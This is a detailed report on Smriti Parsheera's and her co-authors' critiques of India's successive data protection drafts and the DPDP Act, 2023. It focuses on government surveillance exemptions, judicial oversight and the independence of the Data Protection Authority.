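# Smriti Parsheera on India's Data Protection Law, from the Srikrishna Committee to the DPDP Act

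## Background: the right to privacy, five drafts of a law, and Parsheera's part in the debate

Smriti Parsheera is an Indian lawyer and technology policy researcher who has commented on India's data protection law since a government committee started work on it in 2017. That work led to the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act), the country's first general statute on what companies and public bodies may do with information about individuals. Four earlier drafts differed considerably from each other and from the bill that Parliament passed. Parsheera's commentary often returns to how far the government can exempt its own agencies from the law and whether the body that enforces the law is independent of the government.

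While the government consulted on the 2018 and 2019 drafts of the law, Parsheera worked at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy (NIPFP), a research institute in New Delhi. According to a biography by the digital rights organisation SFLC.in, she helped set up the institute's technology policy work and led it, after jobs at the Competition Commission of India, the United Nations Development Programme and a commission on the reform of India's financial laws. That background may be why so much of her writing on privacy concerns appointments, powers and procedure. She later joined CyberBRICS, a project at FGV Law School in Brazil. *Smriti Parsheera*, the Interledger Foundation's profile of its former ambassador, describes her as an independent researcher completing a doctorate at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi.

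Most of her writing on the drafts is joint, usually with Rishab Bailey, Vrinda Bhandari and Faiza Rahman. It began within a month of the Supreme Court's 2017 ruling on privacy with *An analysis of Puttaswamy* by Bhandari, Kak, Parsheera and Rahman (2017), which worked out what the ruling required. A joint response to the drafting committee's White Paper followed in 2018. That year, Bhandari, Parsheera and Rahman (2018) also wrote about state surveillance in *India's communication surveillance through the Puttaswamy lens*, and Bailey, Bhandari and colleagues (2018) commented on the first draft of the law in *Response to the Draft Personal Data Protection Bill, 2018*. The group later commented on the 2019 bill.

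Parsheera sets out her views as sole author in Parsheera (2025), *Awaiting the dawn of data protection regulation in India*, the India chapter of an Oxford University Press volume on data law in the BRICS countries. She notes there that her critique of the Act draws on the joint submissions, so the chapter does not independently support them. In 2023 she also co-authored a chapter on public health and privacy with B.N. Srikrishna, whose committee's draft she criticised.

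### Aadhaar and the older law

Much of the pressure for a data protection law came from Aadhaar, the government's digital identity scheme. Aadhaar collects biometric and demographic data from residents, issues each of them a unique identity, and later uses the data to verify who they are. The government launched it in 2009 by executive order, without a statute. A parliamentary committee that reviewed a proposed identity bill concluded that a data protection law had to come first, but the scheme went ahead without one. In 2011 the government set up an expert group on privacy, which recommended a set of principles in October 2012. Several drafts of a privacy bill leaked over the next few years, but none became law. Aadhaar kept growing, often on a mandatory basis, and got its own statute only in 2016. Parsheera says it now covers over 1.4 billion people.

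The general protection that did exist was section 43A of the Information Technology Act, which Parliament added in 2008. The section required a "body corporate" to pay compensation if it failed to maintain reasonable security practices for sensitive personal data and someone suffered a wrongful loss or made a wrongful gain as a result. It covered only sensitive data and regulated only security, so a company could collect far more than it needed and still comply. Government bodies fell outside the definition of a body corporate, so the section did not apply to the operator of the country's largest identity database.

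In 2011, the government issued rules under section 43A that looked more like a modern privacy code, with notice, consent and limits on sending data abroad. But the rules went further than the section that authorised them, so their legal validity was doubtful. Parsheera traces the whole arrangement to the outsourcing industry, which was losing foreign business because India had no data protection provisions. In the available case records, people mostly used section 43A over fraudulent bank transfers, unauthorised access to financial information and falsely obtained SIM cards.

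### The Puttaswamy judgment and the proportionality test

In 2015, during the court challenges to Aadhaar, the Attorney General argued before three Supreme Court judges that the Constitution guarantees no right to privacy, because an eight-judge bench in 1954 and a six-judge bench in 1962 had refused to recognise one. The three judges referred the question to a five-judge bench, which referred it to a bench of nine, large enough to overrule both precedents. On 24 August 2017, in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, all nine judges held that privacy is a fundamental right.

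The ruling's demands on the state are harder to pin down. The judgment runs to 547 pages and six opinions, and the order that all nine judges signed contains no test for deciding when an intrusion is lawful. Bhandari and three colleagues therefore looked for points on which at least five judges agreed. Justice Chandrachud, writing for four judges, required that an intrusion be authorised by a law, that the law pursue a legitimate aim, such as national security or the protection of revenue, and that the means be proportionate to that aim. Justice Kaul, writing alone, set similar requirements and added procedural safeguards against abuse. These five judges form a majority only on the requirements they share, so Bhandari and her colleagues treated Kaul's safeguards as not binding.

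This report uses "proportionality" for the requirement that an intrusion suit a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim needs. The second part of that definition is contested. Bhandari, Kak, Parsheera and Rahman concluded that a majority had accepted the European standard of proportionality, but they also observed that Chandrachud stopped short of its most demanding parts, narrow tailoring and the least restrictive means. They expected later cases to settle how strictly courts would apply the test. Their two statements are in tension, and a good deal depends on which one a court follows. If the state only has to show a rational connection between its means and its aim, a broad exemption for intelligence agencies could well survive, since collecting data has some connection with security, but the same exemption would be hard to defend if the state had to show that nothing less would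 achieve the aim.

In 2018, another bench of the court applied the requirements to the Aadhaar statute. It found that the Act met the requirement for a law and that delivering subsidies and benefits to the right people was a legitimate aim, and it upheld most of the scheme. Bailey, Parsheera and their colleagues read the decision as confirming that proportionality is the standard.

In Puttaswamy, Chandrachud also described privacy as having a negative side, which restrains the state from intruding, and a positive side, which obliges it to protect people's privacy, including by legislation. A data protection law with wide exemptions for the state can therefore fall short of both obligations.

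### Five texts, 2018 to 2023

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) had set up the drafting committee before the judgment, through a memorandum of 31 July 2017, *Constitution of a Committee of Experts* (2017). Srikrishna, a former Supreme Court judge, chaired it. The ministry formed the committee during the Puttaswamy hearings, and Parsheera reads this timing as an attempt to show the court that the government took privacy seriously. The non-final version of her chapter describes the timing correctly but in one place gives the year as 2018. Five of the committee's ten members held government posts, including the chief executive of the authority that runs Aadhaar.

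Five texts followed.

| Text | Date | Origin | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 draft (Personal Data Protection Bill, 2018) | 27 July 2018 | Srikrishna Committee | MeitY took public comments; the government never introduced it |
| 2019 bill (Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019) | 11 December 2019 | Government | Went to a Joint Parliamentary Committee (JPC); withdrawn 3 August 2022 |
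| JPC text (Data Protection Bill, 2021) | 16 December 2021 | JPC | Fell with the 2019 bill |
| 2022 draft (Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2022) | 18 November 2022 | MeitY | Public comments until 2 January 2023; reworked |
| 2023 bill (Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023) | 3 August 2023 | Government | Became the DPDP Act on 11 August 2023 |

The date of the first draft comes from *Report Summary on A Free and Fair Digital Economy* by PRS Legislative Research, a non-profit that tracks the Indian Parliament. The dates for the 2019 bill and the JPC text come from the *Supplementary List of Business* (2022), the agenda for the day the bill was withdrawn in the Lok Sabha, the directly elected lower house. Parsheera's chapter dates the 2022 draft to December, but MeitY's consultation page, *Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2022* (2022), gives 18 November as the opening date.

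The withdrawal surprised people who had followed the bill through two years of committee work. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, explained on Twitter that the JPC had recommended 81 amendments to the 99-section bill and made 12 major recommendations, as JURIST's *Indian government withdraws data protection bill from parliament* (2022) reported. Those changes could justify a rewrite, but the JPC had already produced one. Parsheera suspects there were other reasons. Companies had objected to the cost of compliance, and the press had reported that American industry bodies wanted a new working group to discuss the bill. She thinks these pressures are "likely" to have shaped the eventual Act. The lighter duties on companies in the later texts are consistent with that account, but the ministry may instead have come to prefer a shorter law.

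Her criticism of the consultation that followed has stronger evidence. MeitY announced that it would not publish any responses to the 2022 draft, so that people could comment freely. Parsheera objects that this deterred open debate. Respondents could still publish their own comments, and some did, including SFLC.in, but the public could not see the rest or check whose arguments the ministry had accepted. The secrecy also makes Parsheera's suspicion about industry pressure very hard to test.

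Parliament passed the last text within six days of its introduction. The government introduced the bill on 3 August 2023, the Lok Sabha, the lower house, passed it on 7 August, and the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, passed it on 9 August. PRS Legislative Research's record of the session, *Legislation*, lists 56 minutes of debate with eight participants in the lower house and 69 minutes with six in the upper. No standing committee examined the bill. The upper house approved it by voice vote after opposition members had walked out over the conflict in the state of Manipur, according to Telangana Today's *Parliament passes Digital Personal Data Protection Bill 2023* (2023), so the government was not solely responsible for the limited debate there.

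Parsheera calls the bill "hurriedly rushed" and argues that its passage undid half a decade of consultation. She contrasts it with Brazil's data protection law, which took about as long but developed more coherently from one stage to the next. The same PRS record supports her on speed, but also shows that haste was normal that session. The Lok Sabha gave only two of the bills it passed more time than this one, and the only newly introduced bills to go to a standing committee were three on criminal law. This weakens any suggestion that the government singled out the data bill, but it doesn't show that the bill was debated well.

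The consultation was arguably "undone" only in part. The public had about six weeks to comment on the 2022 draft, and parts of the older drafts survive in the Act. But the 2019 bill had 98 sections and the Act has 44, and the public could not comment on the changes that the ministry made between January and August 2023. Years of argument over the 2018 and 2019 texts had largely concerned provisions that are not in the Act.

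### Fiduciaries, principals and rules

The terms *data fiduciary* and *data principal* appear in all five texts. A data fiduciary is a person or body that decides why and how to process personal data, and a data principal is the individual whom the data concerns. European law calls them the data controller and the data subject. The Srikrishna Committee took the word "fiduciary" from the law of trust relationships. According to PRS Legislative Research's summary, the committee reasoned that because people depend on a service provider to get the service, the provider owes them fair dealing and may use their data only for authorised purposes. Parsheera accepts this idea but thinks the name implies a high level of responsibility that the Act's duties do not always match.

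The definition of a data fiduciary covers both public and private bodies, as Roy and Zanfir-Fortuna (2023) point out in *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of India, Explained*. This is the big change from section 43A. A police force or a welfare department now has a fiduciary's duties, as a bank does, unless the law exempts it. A provision that does so is called a *state exemption*, and most of the argument about government power in the later drafts is about how wide the exemption should be and who decides when it applies.

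A statute is also harder to change than the rules made under it. Changing an Act takes a new bill, a vote in both houses and the President's assent. *Rules* are detailed provisions that the government writes under powers the Act gives it, and the government can rewrite them without passing a new law. *Regulations*, in Indian usage, are written by a regulator that the statute has given that power. For example, the government has to go back to Parliament to change who chooses a regulator's members if the Act names those people, but it can make the change itself if the Act leaves the matter to rules.

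A data protection statute has to leave out some technical details, and Parsheera and her co-authors never asked for all of them to be included. In 2018, for instance, they wanted the regulator to set the standard for anonymising data. They are concerned about provisions that protect people or the regulator from the government, because these safeguards are worth much less if the government can change them on its own.

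The DPDP Act leaves many decisions to the government, including when each provision takes effect. MeitY published draft rules in January 2025 and final rules that November. In March 2026, Sukriti and Srivastava's *Looking Beyond Individual Privacy* still described India as "poised for the enforcement" of the Act.

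## The 2018 draft bill: surveillance without a judge and the design of the regulator

In October 2018 Bailey, Bhandari, Parsheera and Rahman published a summary of the comments they had sent to MeitY on the Srikrishna Committee's draft. Overall, they considered the draft a "reasonably strong framework" and found its principles and individual rights fairly comprehensive, particularly where private companies were processing the data. The praise partly reflects a low starting point, since they also wrote that virtually any change to Indian law at the time would be a significant improvement. Their main objections were to the exemptions for government agencies, the design of the DPA and the limits on sending data abroad.

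Amba Kak, then Mozilla's policy adviser in India, said much the same in The Quint's *Experts React to Data Protection Bill*, though she had worked with three of the four authors on an earlier submission. PRS Legislative Research's *The Personal Data Protection (Draft) Bill, 2018* identified another gap in the limits on the state. The committee's report had argued that public bodies should be able to skip consent only for welfare benefits and regulatory functions, but its draft bill let them skip it for any state service. A state-owned bank could therefore process a customer's data without consent where a private bank could not.

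### Sections 42 and 43

Section 42 of the draft dealt with the security of the state and section 43 with crime. A marked-up copy of *The Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019* (2019) preserves the 2018 wording of both. Under section 42, an agency could process personal data in the interests of state security only if a law authorised the processing, the agency followed the procedure in that law, and the processing was necessary for the security interest and proportionate to it.

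An agency that met these conditions was exempt from most of the bill, including the rules on consent and notice, the limits on collection and storage, and people's rights to see and correct their data. Its only remaining duties were to process data fairly and reasonably (section 4) and to maintain security safeguards such as encryption and protection against misuse (section 31).

The committee deliberately chose the phrase "security of the state", which comes from the Constitution. The Caravan's *Srikrishna Committee’s data-protection bill would require Parliament to enact a law* (2018) quotes a pre-release draft of the committee's report, which rejected "national security" as alien to Indian constitutional law. The committee reasoned that the constitutional phrase implies a threat grave enough to overthrow the state or fundamentally affect its security.

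Section 43 had no such threshold. It covered the prevention, detection, investigation and prosecution of any offence "or any other contravention of law", which would include a parking violation. It also required a law, necessity and proportionality, but it did not require the agency to follow the procedure in that law. Bailey and colleagues saw no reason for the difference and wanted the same condition in both sections. (Parsheera's first comments to The Quint, in July, had treated procedure as a condition of both exemptions, so the October response is the more accurate reading.)

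In other ways, section 43 was the stricter of the two. The police generally had to delete the data once the case was over, unless they needed it for a database that was a proportionate measure against future crime. For victims and witnesses, the exemption applied only if complying with the law would harm the investigation.

Parsheera told The Quint that the committee had essentially written the Puttaswamy tests into the draft, "which was expected". She and her co-authors had asked for this in January. Their remaining complaint was that the draft did not say who would apply the tests. In *Placing surveillance reforms in the data protection debate* (August 2018), Bailey, Bhandari and colleagues asked who should decide whether an intrusion was necessary and proportionate, and on what factors. They also asked whether "a law" meant only one permitting the interception, or also a statute establishing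 the agency.

Under the Telegraph Act and the Information Technology Act, the executive itself decides whether to allow interception. The central or state Home Secretary approves an agency's request, and a review committee, also part of the executive, checks the order later. According to the Centre for Internet & Society, the Intelligence Bureau reports to the Home Minister, so the agency and the official who approves its requests can answer to the same minister.

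The review of orders after they are issued is also weak. The central government issued 7,500 to 9,000 interception orders a month, according to the draft report that The Caravan obtained. The review committee met once every two months, so it had 15,000 to 18,000 orders to consider at each meeting, which the draft report called "an unrealistic task". Adding the words "necessary and proportionate" to the statute would change little if the same officials applied them in the same way. A court could still enforce the test afterwards, but only if somebody found out about the surveillance and brought a case.

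### What the committee recommended but did not draft

The Srikrishna Committee agreed that review by officials alone was not enough. Its report recommended that a district judge hear the intelligence agencies' requests in closed proceedings. Approvals would expire unless the judge was satisfied that the purpose was still relevant. Agencies would also report periodically on their activities, which a parliamentary committee would review.

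None of this is in the draft bill. The committee instead urged the government to "expeditiously bring in a law" on the oversight of intelligence gathering. It said its recommendations were not directly part of the data protection law but were needed for that law to work properly.

The committee had an argument for dividing the work this way. Its report, as Firstpost quotes it, allowed the security exemption only under "a law that meets the test of constitutionality". The Intelligence Bureau and the Research and Analysis Wing, India's foreign intelligence service, operated without such a law. The draft report said that their intelligence gathering failed the first Puttaswamy requirement because the government had set them up by executive order. Section 42 would thus have put pressure on Parliament to pass an intelligence statute. The Caravan argued that if Parliament enacted the data protection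 bill alone, all the agencies' intelligence gathering would become illegal.

However, that pressure depended on enforcement. The Caravan found no clear consequence, in the version of the bill it had obtained, for an agency that broke the conditions, apart from a general penalty of up to five million rupees. That version also left unclear what an agency should do with intelligence based on improperly processed data.

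Bailey and colleagues accepted that a data protection law might be the wrong place for complete reform of the intelligence services. But surveillance was already happening under the Telegraph and Information Technology Acts, and they thought the committee should have proposed amendments to those Acts at once. Parsheera had also said this in July. The committee's draft already amended parts of the Information Technology Act and the Right to Information Act, so it is hard to see why the draft could not have included a clause on judicial approval.

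Parsheera told The Quint that the committee had cited her NIPFP team's work on prior approval by judges, review by Parliament and risk management, so the team and the committee did not arrive at the idea of judicial approval separately.

### The oversight proposals

The group set out its alternative in a 2018 working paper by Bailey, Bhandari and colleagues, *Use of personal data by intelligence and law enforcement agencies*, and repeated most of it in the October response. A judge would examine each request before surveillance began, or afterwards in an emergency. The judge could sit in a specialised court or in an independent body such as the DPA, with a right of appeal. The paper cited the United States, Britain, Germany and Canada as countries that generally require a judge's approval in advance. It also acknowledged that the American foreign intelligence surveillance court has been criticised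 for its secrecy. Most of the group's other proposals would help to expose a judge's mistakes.

One of these was deferred notice. Once the surveillance ended, the agency would have to tell the person concerned, unless the judicial body agreed that doing so would defeat the purpose. That person could then challenge the surveillance and seek a remedy, as could anyone with a reasonable fear of being watched. Companies that received interception orders could contest their scope.

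The 2018 draft offered much less. Its definition of harm included surveillance that a person would not reasonably expect, but the provisions that section 42 set aside included the ordinary complaints procedure in section 39. The chapters on penalties still applied, though they were of little use to someone who never learned of the surveillance.

The proposals also included public reports from the agencies and their overseers, and permission for companies to publish the number of requests they received. Each agency would appoint a privacy officer to examine requests and write an opinion on them before they reached the judge. People would have access to their data and be able to correct it as far as possible.

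The August post also proposed barring courts from admitting evidence that an agency had obtained in breach of data protection or surveillance law. Indian courts can admit such evidence, so investigators lose little by ignoring the rules. A bar would probably affect the police more than the other proposals would, because the police need convictions. It would matter less to an intelligence agency that never intends to take its material to court.

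The number of orders is also a problem for the judicial proposal. At the rate in the draft report, judges would have to decide 250 to 300 central government requests a day, not counting those from the states. Bailey and colleagues partly addressed this with what they called a risk-based approach, under which agencies with limited resources would concentrate on credible threats. The committee endorsed this approach in its report but left it out of the bill. Neither the August post nor the October response estimates how many judges the scheme would need. Unless there were fewer requests or enough judges, the judicial check could become as cursory as the existing review.

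### The Data Protection Authority

Parsheera thought the debate over the draft had neglected the regulator. In her own article for The Quint that September, *Data Protection Bill*, she noted that people had discussed consent, data localisation and surveillance at length, and argued that it was time to consider the procedural parts of the law. The headline called the draft a "lukewarm effort" towards a strong DPA.

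In their joint response a month later, Bailey and colleagues suggested adding part-time members to the DPA, which under the draft had a chairperson and six full-time members. The part-time members would come from outside the management and could bring in expertise and notice if the agency was badly run. The draft had a judge-led selection committee recommend members, but section 50(3) left the committee's procedure to government rules. Bailey and colleagues wanted the Act itself to make the committee disclose the documents it considered and publish a report with its minutes, its criteria and the reasons for each choice.

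They had similar concerns about the DPA's own power to make regulations. The draft provided for effective public participation only in the DPA's codes of practice. They proposed that the DPA assess the expected costs and benefits of every regulation, look for the cheapest way to achieve its aim, and explain why it had accepted or rejected the public's comments.

The duty to explain seems sound, but the cost-benefit requirement carries a risk that the response does not discuss. A company can usually estimate what a rule will cost it, while the benefit of preventing a privacy breach is much harder to put a figure on. A regulator that applied the requirement too literally could favour the companies it supervises.

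The response also asked for formal agreements, which the draft had made optional, between the DPA and other regulators with overlapping work. This coordination would include ministries, because some of them regulate directly.

### A separate ombudsman for complaints

The most ambitious proposal for the regulator came before the draft bill. The Srikrishna Committee published a White Paper in November 2017 and, according to NIPFP's *Response to the White Paper on a Data Protection Framework for India*, took comments until 31 January 2018. Parsheera responded jointly with Bhandari, Kak, Rahman and Renuka Sane. Their summary, *Towards a data protection framework for India* (Bhandari, Kak and colleagues, 2018), proposed two agencies. The DPA would write regulations and supervise companies and public bodies, while a Data Protection Redress Authority would decide complaints from individuals.

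They took the idea from the Financial Sector Legislative Reforms Commission, which had recommended the same separation for financial regulation. The first of their two reasons for the separation was that a single agency with limited staff and money would face so many complaints that either its handling of them or its supervision would suffer.

The second was a conflict of interest. If thousands of people complain about the same practice, companies are probably breaking the law, but the regulator may also have written a poor rule or failed to enforce a good one. A DPA that ruled on those complaints would be judging its own work and would have a reason to play down the problem. A separate agency would not have this conflict, but it would have to pass information about complaints to the DPA so that the DPA could correct its regulations or act against the companies.

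The committee's draft instead placed complaints with an adjudication wing inside the DPA, staffed by specialists with at least seven years' experience. The earlier version that The Caravan saw had called the adjudicating authority a "data ombudsman". In October Bailey and colleagues argued again for an independent redress agency or ombudsman. If the government kept complaints within the DPA, they wanted at least the option of mediation before a case went to an adjudicating officer.

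A separate wing partly answers the conflict-of-interest argument, because the officers who decide complaints do not write the regulations. But they still work for the DPA, and their findings may reflect badly on it. The workload argument is less conclusive, because two agencies need two budgets and two sets of staff, and a government could underfund both. The financial model was also only a recommendation, so it could not show how well the separation works in practice.

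### Local storage and prison terms

Sections 40 and 41 of the draft required every data fiduciary to keep a copy of all personal data in India, though the government could grant exceptions. Data that the government classed as "critical" could be processed only in India. According to PRS Legislative Research, the committee argued that local storage would give investigators faster access to data, help prevent foreign surveillance and support Indian research in artificial intelligence.

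Bailey and colleagues considered these requirements disproportionate. In their view, a privacy law should make companies store data locally only where the gain in privacy outweighs the burden on businesses and free expression, and the committee had not shown that it did. They thought binding contracts, or a check on the other country's law before a transfer, could protect the data with less intrusion. They did not rule out localisation, but wanted a cost-benefit analysis and public consultation before any such order.

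PRS Legislative Research doubted that requiring local copies of data would speed up investigations, since a company registered abroad might still insist on the slow treaty process for requests between governments. If local copies did make access easier, agencies would still not need a judge's approval to get the data.

The four authors also objected to the criminal provisions in sections 90 to 93. A person who knowingly, intentionally or recklessly obtained, disclosed or sold personal data in breach of the law, and caused harm by doing so, could go to prison. So could someone who re-identified people in data from which a company had removed their names. According to PRS Legislative Research, the maximum term for obtaining, disclosing or selling data was five years. The offences were cognisable and non-bailable, meaning the police could arrest a suspect without a warrant and the suspect had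 no automatic right to bail.

Bailey and colleagues called these provisions "draconian, vague and overly broad". They cited an Australian evidence review that found the threat of imprisonment has only a small deterrent effect, and noted that Britain's Data Protection Act punishes comparable offences with fines and allows a public-interest defence. They read the Indian draft as also criminalising ethical hackers and researchers who test whether anonymisation works. This was hard to reconcile with the draft's definition of anonymisation as "irreversible", because the usual way to find out whether a dataset meets that standard is to try to re-identify the people in it.

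## The 2019 bill and the parliamentary committee: wider exemptions and a regulator chosen by officials

The government introduced its own bill in December 2019. It dropped most of the conditions that the 2018 draft had placed on exemptions for government agencies, and took the judge off the committee that would choose the regulator. The joint parliamentary committee (JPC) that reviewed the bill had 30 members from both houses and was chaired by P.P. Chaudhary, a former junior law minister. It invited public comments and took two years.

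Parsheera first responded to the bill alone, writing in January 2020 for MediaNama, an Indian technology news site, about the design of the DPA. In April she and her usual co-authors published a longer response, *Comments on the draft Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019* (Bailey, Bhandari and colleagues, 2020), which also covered the exemptions. The criticism of the exemptions is the group's, but she had already made several of the points about the regulator on her own. The four authors complained that the government had never explained why it departed from the 2018 draft.

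### Section 35

Section 35 allowed the central government to exempt any government agency from some or all of the Act. The government only had to be satisfied that this was "necessary or expedient" to protect state security, public order, India's sovereignty and integrity or its good relations with other countries, or to prevent incitement to serious offences against those interests. It had to record its reasons in writing, but the section did not require it to publish them. The exemption appears to have covered anyone who shared data with the agency, such as a phone company handing over customer records.

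The Centre for Internet and Society's *Personal Data Protection Bill 2019*, an annotated copy of the bill, noted that section 35 removed the 2018 draft's four-part test of law, procedure, necessity and proportionality.

Bailey and colleagues thought "expedient" was so hard to check that it could become a test of mere convenience. They also objected to the longer list of purposes. The 2018 draft had allowed the exemption only for state security, but the new list resembled the grounds for restricting free speech in Article 19(2) of the Constitution. They worried most about the addition of "public order", because the courts require a less serious threat for it than for state security. A violent local protest, for example, might disturb public order without endangering the state.

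They also argued that section 35 failed the Puttaswamy test because it did not require an exemption to be proportionate to its aim. The constitutional requirement would still have bound the government, but the statute itself would not have imposed that limit on officials deciding on an exemption.

The bill mentioned procedures, safeguards and oversight for exempt agencies but left the government to write them as rules, so the government would have set the limits on its own agencies. The Centre for Internet and Society added that the section listing the government's rule-making powers did not mention these safeguards.

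Bailey and colleagues saw no reason to exempt agencies from the whole Act. They noted that Britain does not fully exempt even its law enforcement agencies from data protection law. An intelligence agency may have good reason not to tell a suspect that it holds a file on him, but that does not justify storing the file insecurely or keeping it forever.

The bill also did not provide for a judge or any other independent body to review an exemption, either when the government granted it or later. Interception orders under the telegraph rules go to a review committee afterwards, as the Centre for Internet and Society observed, but Section 35 did not guarantee even this weak check.

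The four authors' first choice was to delete section 35 and reform the surveillance laws separately. Section 36(a) would still have exempted the agencies' work on crime, which would include most terrorism and espionage cases. But intelligence gathering unconnected with any offence would have lost its exemption, and it is hard to imagine a government accepting that.

Their fallback was to write limits into the Act. An exemption would have to be proportionate, and only the security of the state could justify it. Exempt agencies would still have to process data fairly, limit how long they kept it and keep it secure. Both the exemption and what the agency did under it would be subject to judicial oversight. This was close to section 42 of the 2018 draft, but it added a role for a judge, which the Srikrishna Committee had recommended but left out of its bill.

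In her 2025 chapter, Parsheera also suggests that each exempt agency appoint a retired judge to approve its processing of personal data. A judge inside the agency would be less independent than a court, but the agency could appoint the judge without waiting for wider reform of surveillance law.

### The committee's defence and the dissents

JURIST's *India parliament committee publishes report on data protection bill* (2021) reports that the JPC kept section 35 but added a requirement that the procedure for an exempt agency be "just, fair, reasonable and proportionate". This gave courts a standard for judging the procedure, which the 2019 text had lacked, but the standard did not apply to the decision to exempt the agency. The government could still grant an exemption on the same broad grounds because it was expedient, and could still write the procedure itself.

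According to PRS Legislative Research's *Joint Parliamentary Committee Report Summary*, the committee defended the exemption by pointing to the reasonable restrictions that the Constitution allows on individual liberty. It accepted that the government might misuse the power and offered the new phrase as the remedy. Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the committee, wrote in The Quint that some members from the governing alliance also thought national security should outweigh individual privacy.

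The constitutional precedent supports having some exemption, which the four authors also accepted in their fallback position. It is a much weaker justification for this one, because a restriction on a constitutional right has to be reasonable, and a court can test whether it is. The committee's argument does not justify exempting an agency from every provision or allowing an exemption merely because it is expedient.

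Goyal, Somayajula and colleagues (2022) reviewed each of the committee's recommendations in *Referencer on the JPC's recommendations for the Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019*, written for the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a New Delhi think tank. They called the new phrase an improvement but preferred the 2018 wording, which the Congress member Jairam Ramesh had asked the committee to restore.

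Eight members, including Ramesh, dissented in seven separate notes. According to BloombergQuint, Ramesh objected in his note that the bill treated the government as a privileged class whose work is always in the public interest. But he praised the democratic way the committee had worked when it adopted the report on 22 November 2021, according to Rediff (2021). Manish Tewari, also of the Congress party, told reporters that he disagreed with the bill's fundamental design.

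Tewari also proposed that section 35 require the government to get approval from the appellate tribunal, which would hear appeals under the proposed law, before exempting an agency. Parsheera describes this as similar to the safeguards she and her co-authors had wanted. She doubts that the existing telecom tribunal, later designated to hear appeals under the DPDP Act, is the best body for this, but would still prefer it to leaving the decision to the executive alone.

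Tewari's scheme would have been much easier to run than judicial approval of every interception, since a tribunal would have to consider a few exemption orders instead of thousands of surveillance requests a month. But it would have provided much less oversight, because once the tribunal had exempted an agency, nobody outside the government would necessarily examine how the agency treated a particular person. The four authors' fallback covered the treatment of individuals as well.

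### Crime prevention and private cameras

Section 36(a) exempted the processing of personal data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute any offence "or any other contravention of any law". The exemption applied without a government order. Anyone who relied on it still had to have a clear and lawful purpose and keep the data secure, but most of the bill's other duties and rights did not apply. These included the duty to process data fairly, which the equivalent exemption in the 2018 draft had preserved.

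Bailey and colleagues noticed that the clause did not limit the exemption to the state. A private person could set up cameras in a public place and claim they were there to prevent crime. They feared that this would encourage vigilantism and private surveillance, and proposed restricting the exemption to the central and state governments and officers those governments had specially authorised.

Section 14 of the bill strengthens their point. It allowed the DPA to permit processing without consent for purposes such as detecting fraud and other unlawful activity, but required it to lay down safeguards. Anyone who could use section 36(a) would have had little need for that permission. If section 36(a) had been restricted to the state, companies would still have had a way to investigate fraud, subject to the DPA's safeguards.

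The authors also thought the clause covered far too many kinds of wrongdoing, possibly including breach of contract. They wanted to limit it to cognisable offences that carry at least three years in prison, and to require that a judge approve the processing before it began and that the processing be proportionate. Agencies would have to respect people's rights to see and correct their data unless this would harm an investigation.

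The 2019 bill also dropped two safeguards that were in the 2018 draft: the extra protection for victims and witnesses, and the general duty to delete data when a case ended. Bailey and colleagues asked for the first to be restored, and the Centre for Internet and Society wanted both restored.

The four authors were also concerned about the bill's definition of "the State". Section 12 let the state process data without consent to provide services and benefits, and the bill borrowed its definition of the state from Article 12 of the Constitution. Courts have read that article broadly so that more public bodies have to respect fundamental rights. It covers electricity boards, research institutions and the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation. In section 12, the same breadth would have let more bodies process data without consent. The authors wanted to exclude these peripheral bodies and make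 the rest show that their processing was proportionate.

They also asked that the bill treat each department as a separate data fiduciary. If the whole state counted as a single fiduciary, a welfare department might not have to tell people that it was passing their data to another part of the government.

### Choosing the regulator

Under the 2019 bill, three senior officials would have recommended the chairperson and members of the DPA. The 2018 draft, the 2019 bill and the two later proposals differed as follows.

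| Proposal | Selection committee |
|---|---|
| 2018 draft | Chief Justice of India or another Supreme Court judge (chair); Cabinet Secretary; an independent expert |
| 2019 bill | Cabinet Secretary (chair); Secretary for Legal Affairs; Secretary for Electronics and Information Technology |
| Bailey and colleagues, 2020 | Chief Justice or a nominee (chair); Cabinet Secretary; Leader of the Opposition; two experts appointed by the Chief Justice after consulting the other two |
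| JPC text, 2021 | The three officials from the 2019 bill; the Attorney General; an expert nominated by the government; a director of an Indian Institute of Technology; a director of an Indian Institute of Management |

In her MediaNama article, Parsheera called the change from the 2018 draft "troubling". She expected the officials to appoint former bureaucrats, who already headed the banking, securities, insurance and telecom regulators. She worried that they would bring the government's hierarchy into a body that was supposed to supervise the government, though she did not doubt that such people could be competent.

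The bill's list of qualifications makes her prediction more plausible. Members needed ten years' experience in one of several fields, including data protection, public administration and national security, so a career civil servant could have qualified without having worked on privacy.

The bill did give the regulator some protection from government influence. Its members would serve for up to five years and could not be reappointed, so they would have no second term to seek. For two years after leaving, they could not work for the government or for a significant data fiduciary (a large or high-risk data user with extra duties). But the government would set their pay, and the bill dropped the 2018 draft's rule against worsening their terms of employment while they were in office. Bailey and colleagues wanted this rule restored.

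Their alternative selection committee would have included the Leader of the Opposition, an idea borrowed from the committee that chooses India's information commissioners. The government would have had only one of the five seats, and the committee would have had to publish its deliberations, votes and recommendations. They also repeated their 2018 request for part-time members on the DPA. Parsheera had argued that the DPA's power to hire consultants was no substitute, because other Indian regulators mostly use such powers to recruit junior researchers.

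The JPC widened the panel. The Quint's *Why Is the JPC Report on the Personal Data Protection Bill Being Criticised?* reported otherwise, but was published before the full report was available. In her 2025 chapter, Parsheera calls the new panel "marginally better" but says it did not do enough to free the selection from government control. The membership supports her criticism, since five of the seven members would have been senior officials, the government's chief lawyer or the government's nominee. The two directors would have brought outside experience, but could not have outvoted the others.

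### Government directions

Section 86 would have allowed the government to give the DPA binding directions on questions of policy, and in the interests of state security, public order and similar concerns. Bailey and colleagues acknowledged that the laws on telecom, airport and petroleum regulators gave the government similarly broad powers. They thought the DPA needed more protection because government agencies would be among the largest bodies it regulated. They wanted to bar directions about ongoing investigations, and pointed to the Competition Act, which excludes technical and administrative matters from the government's directions.

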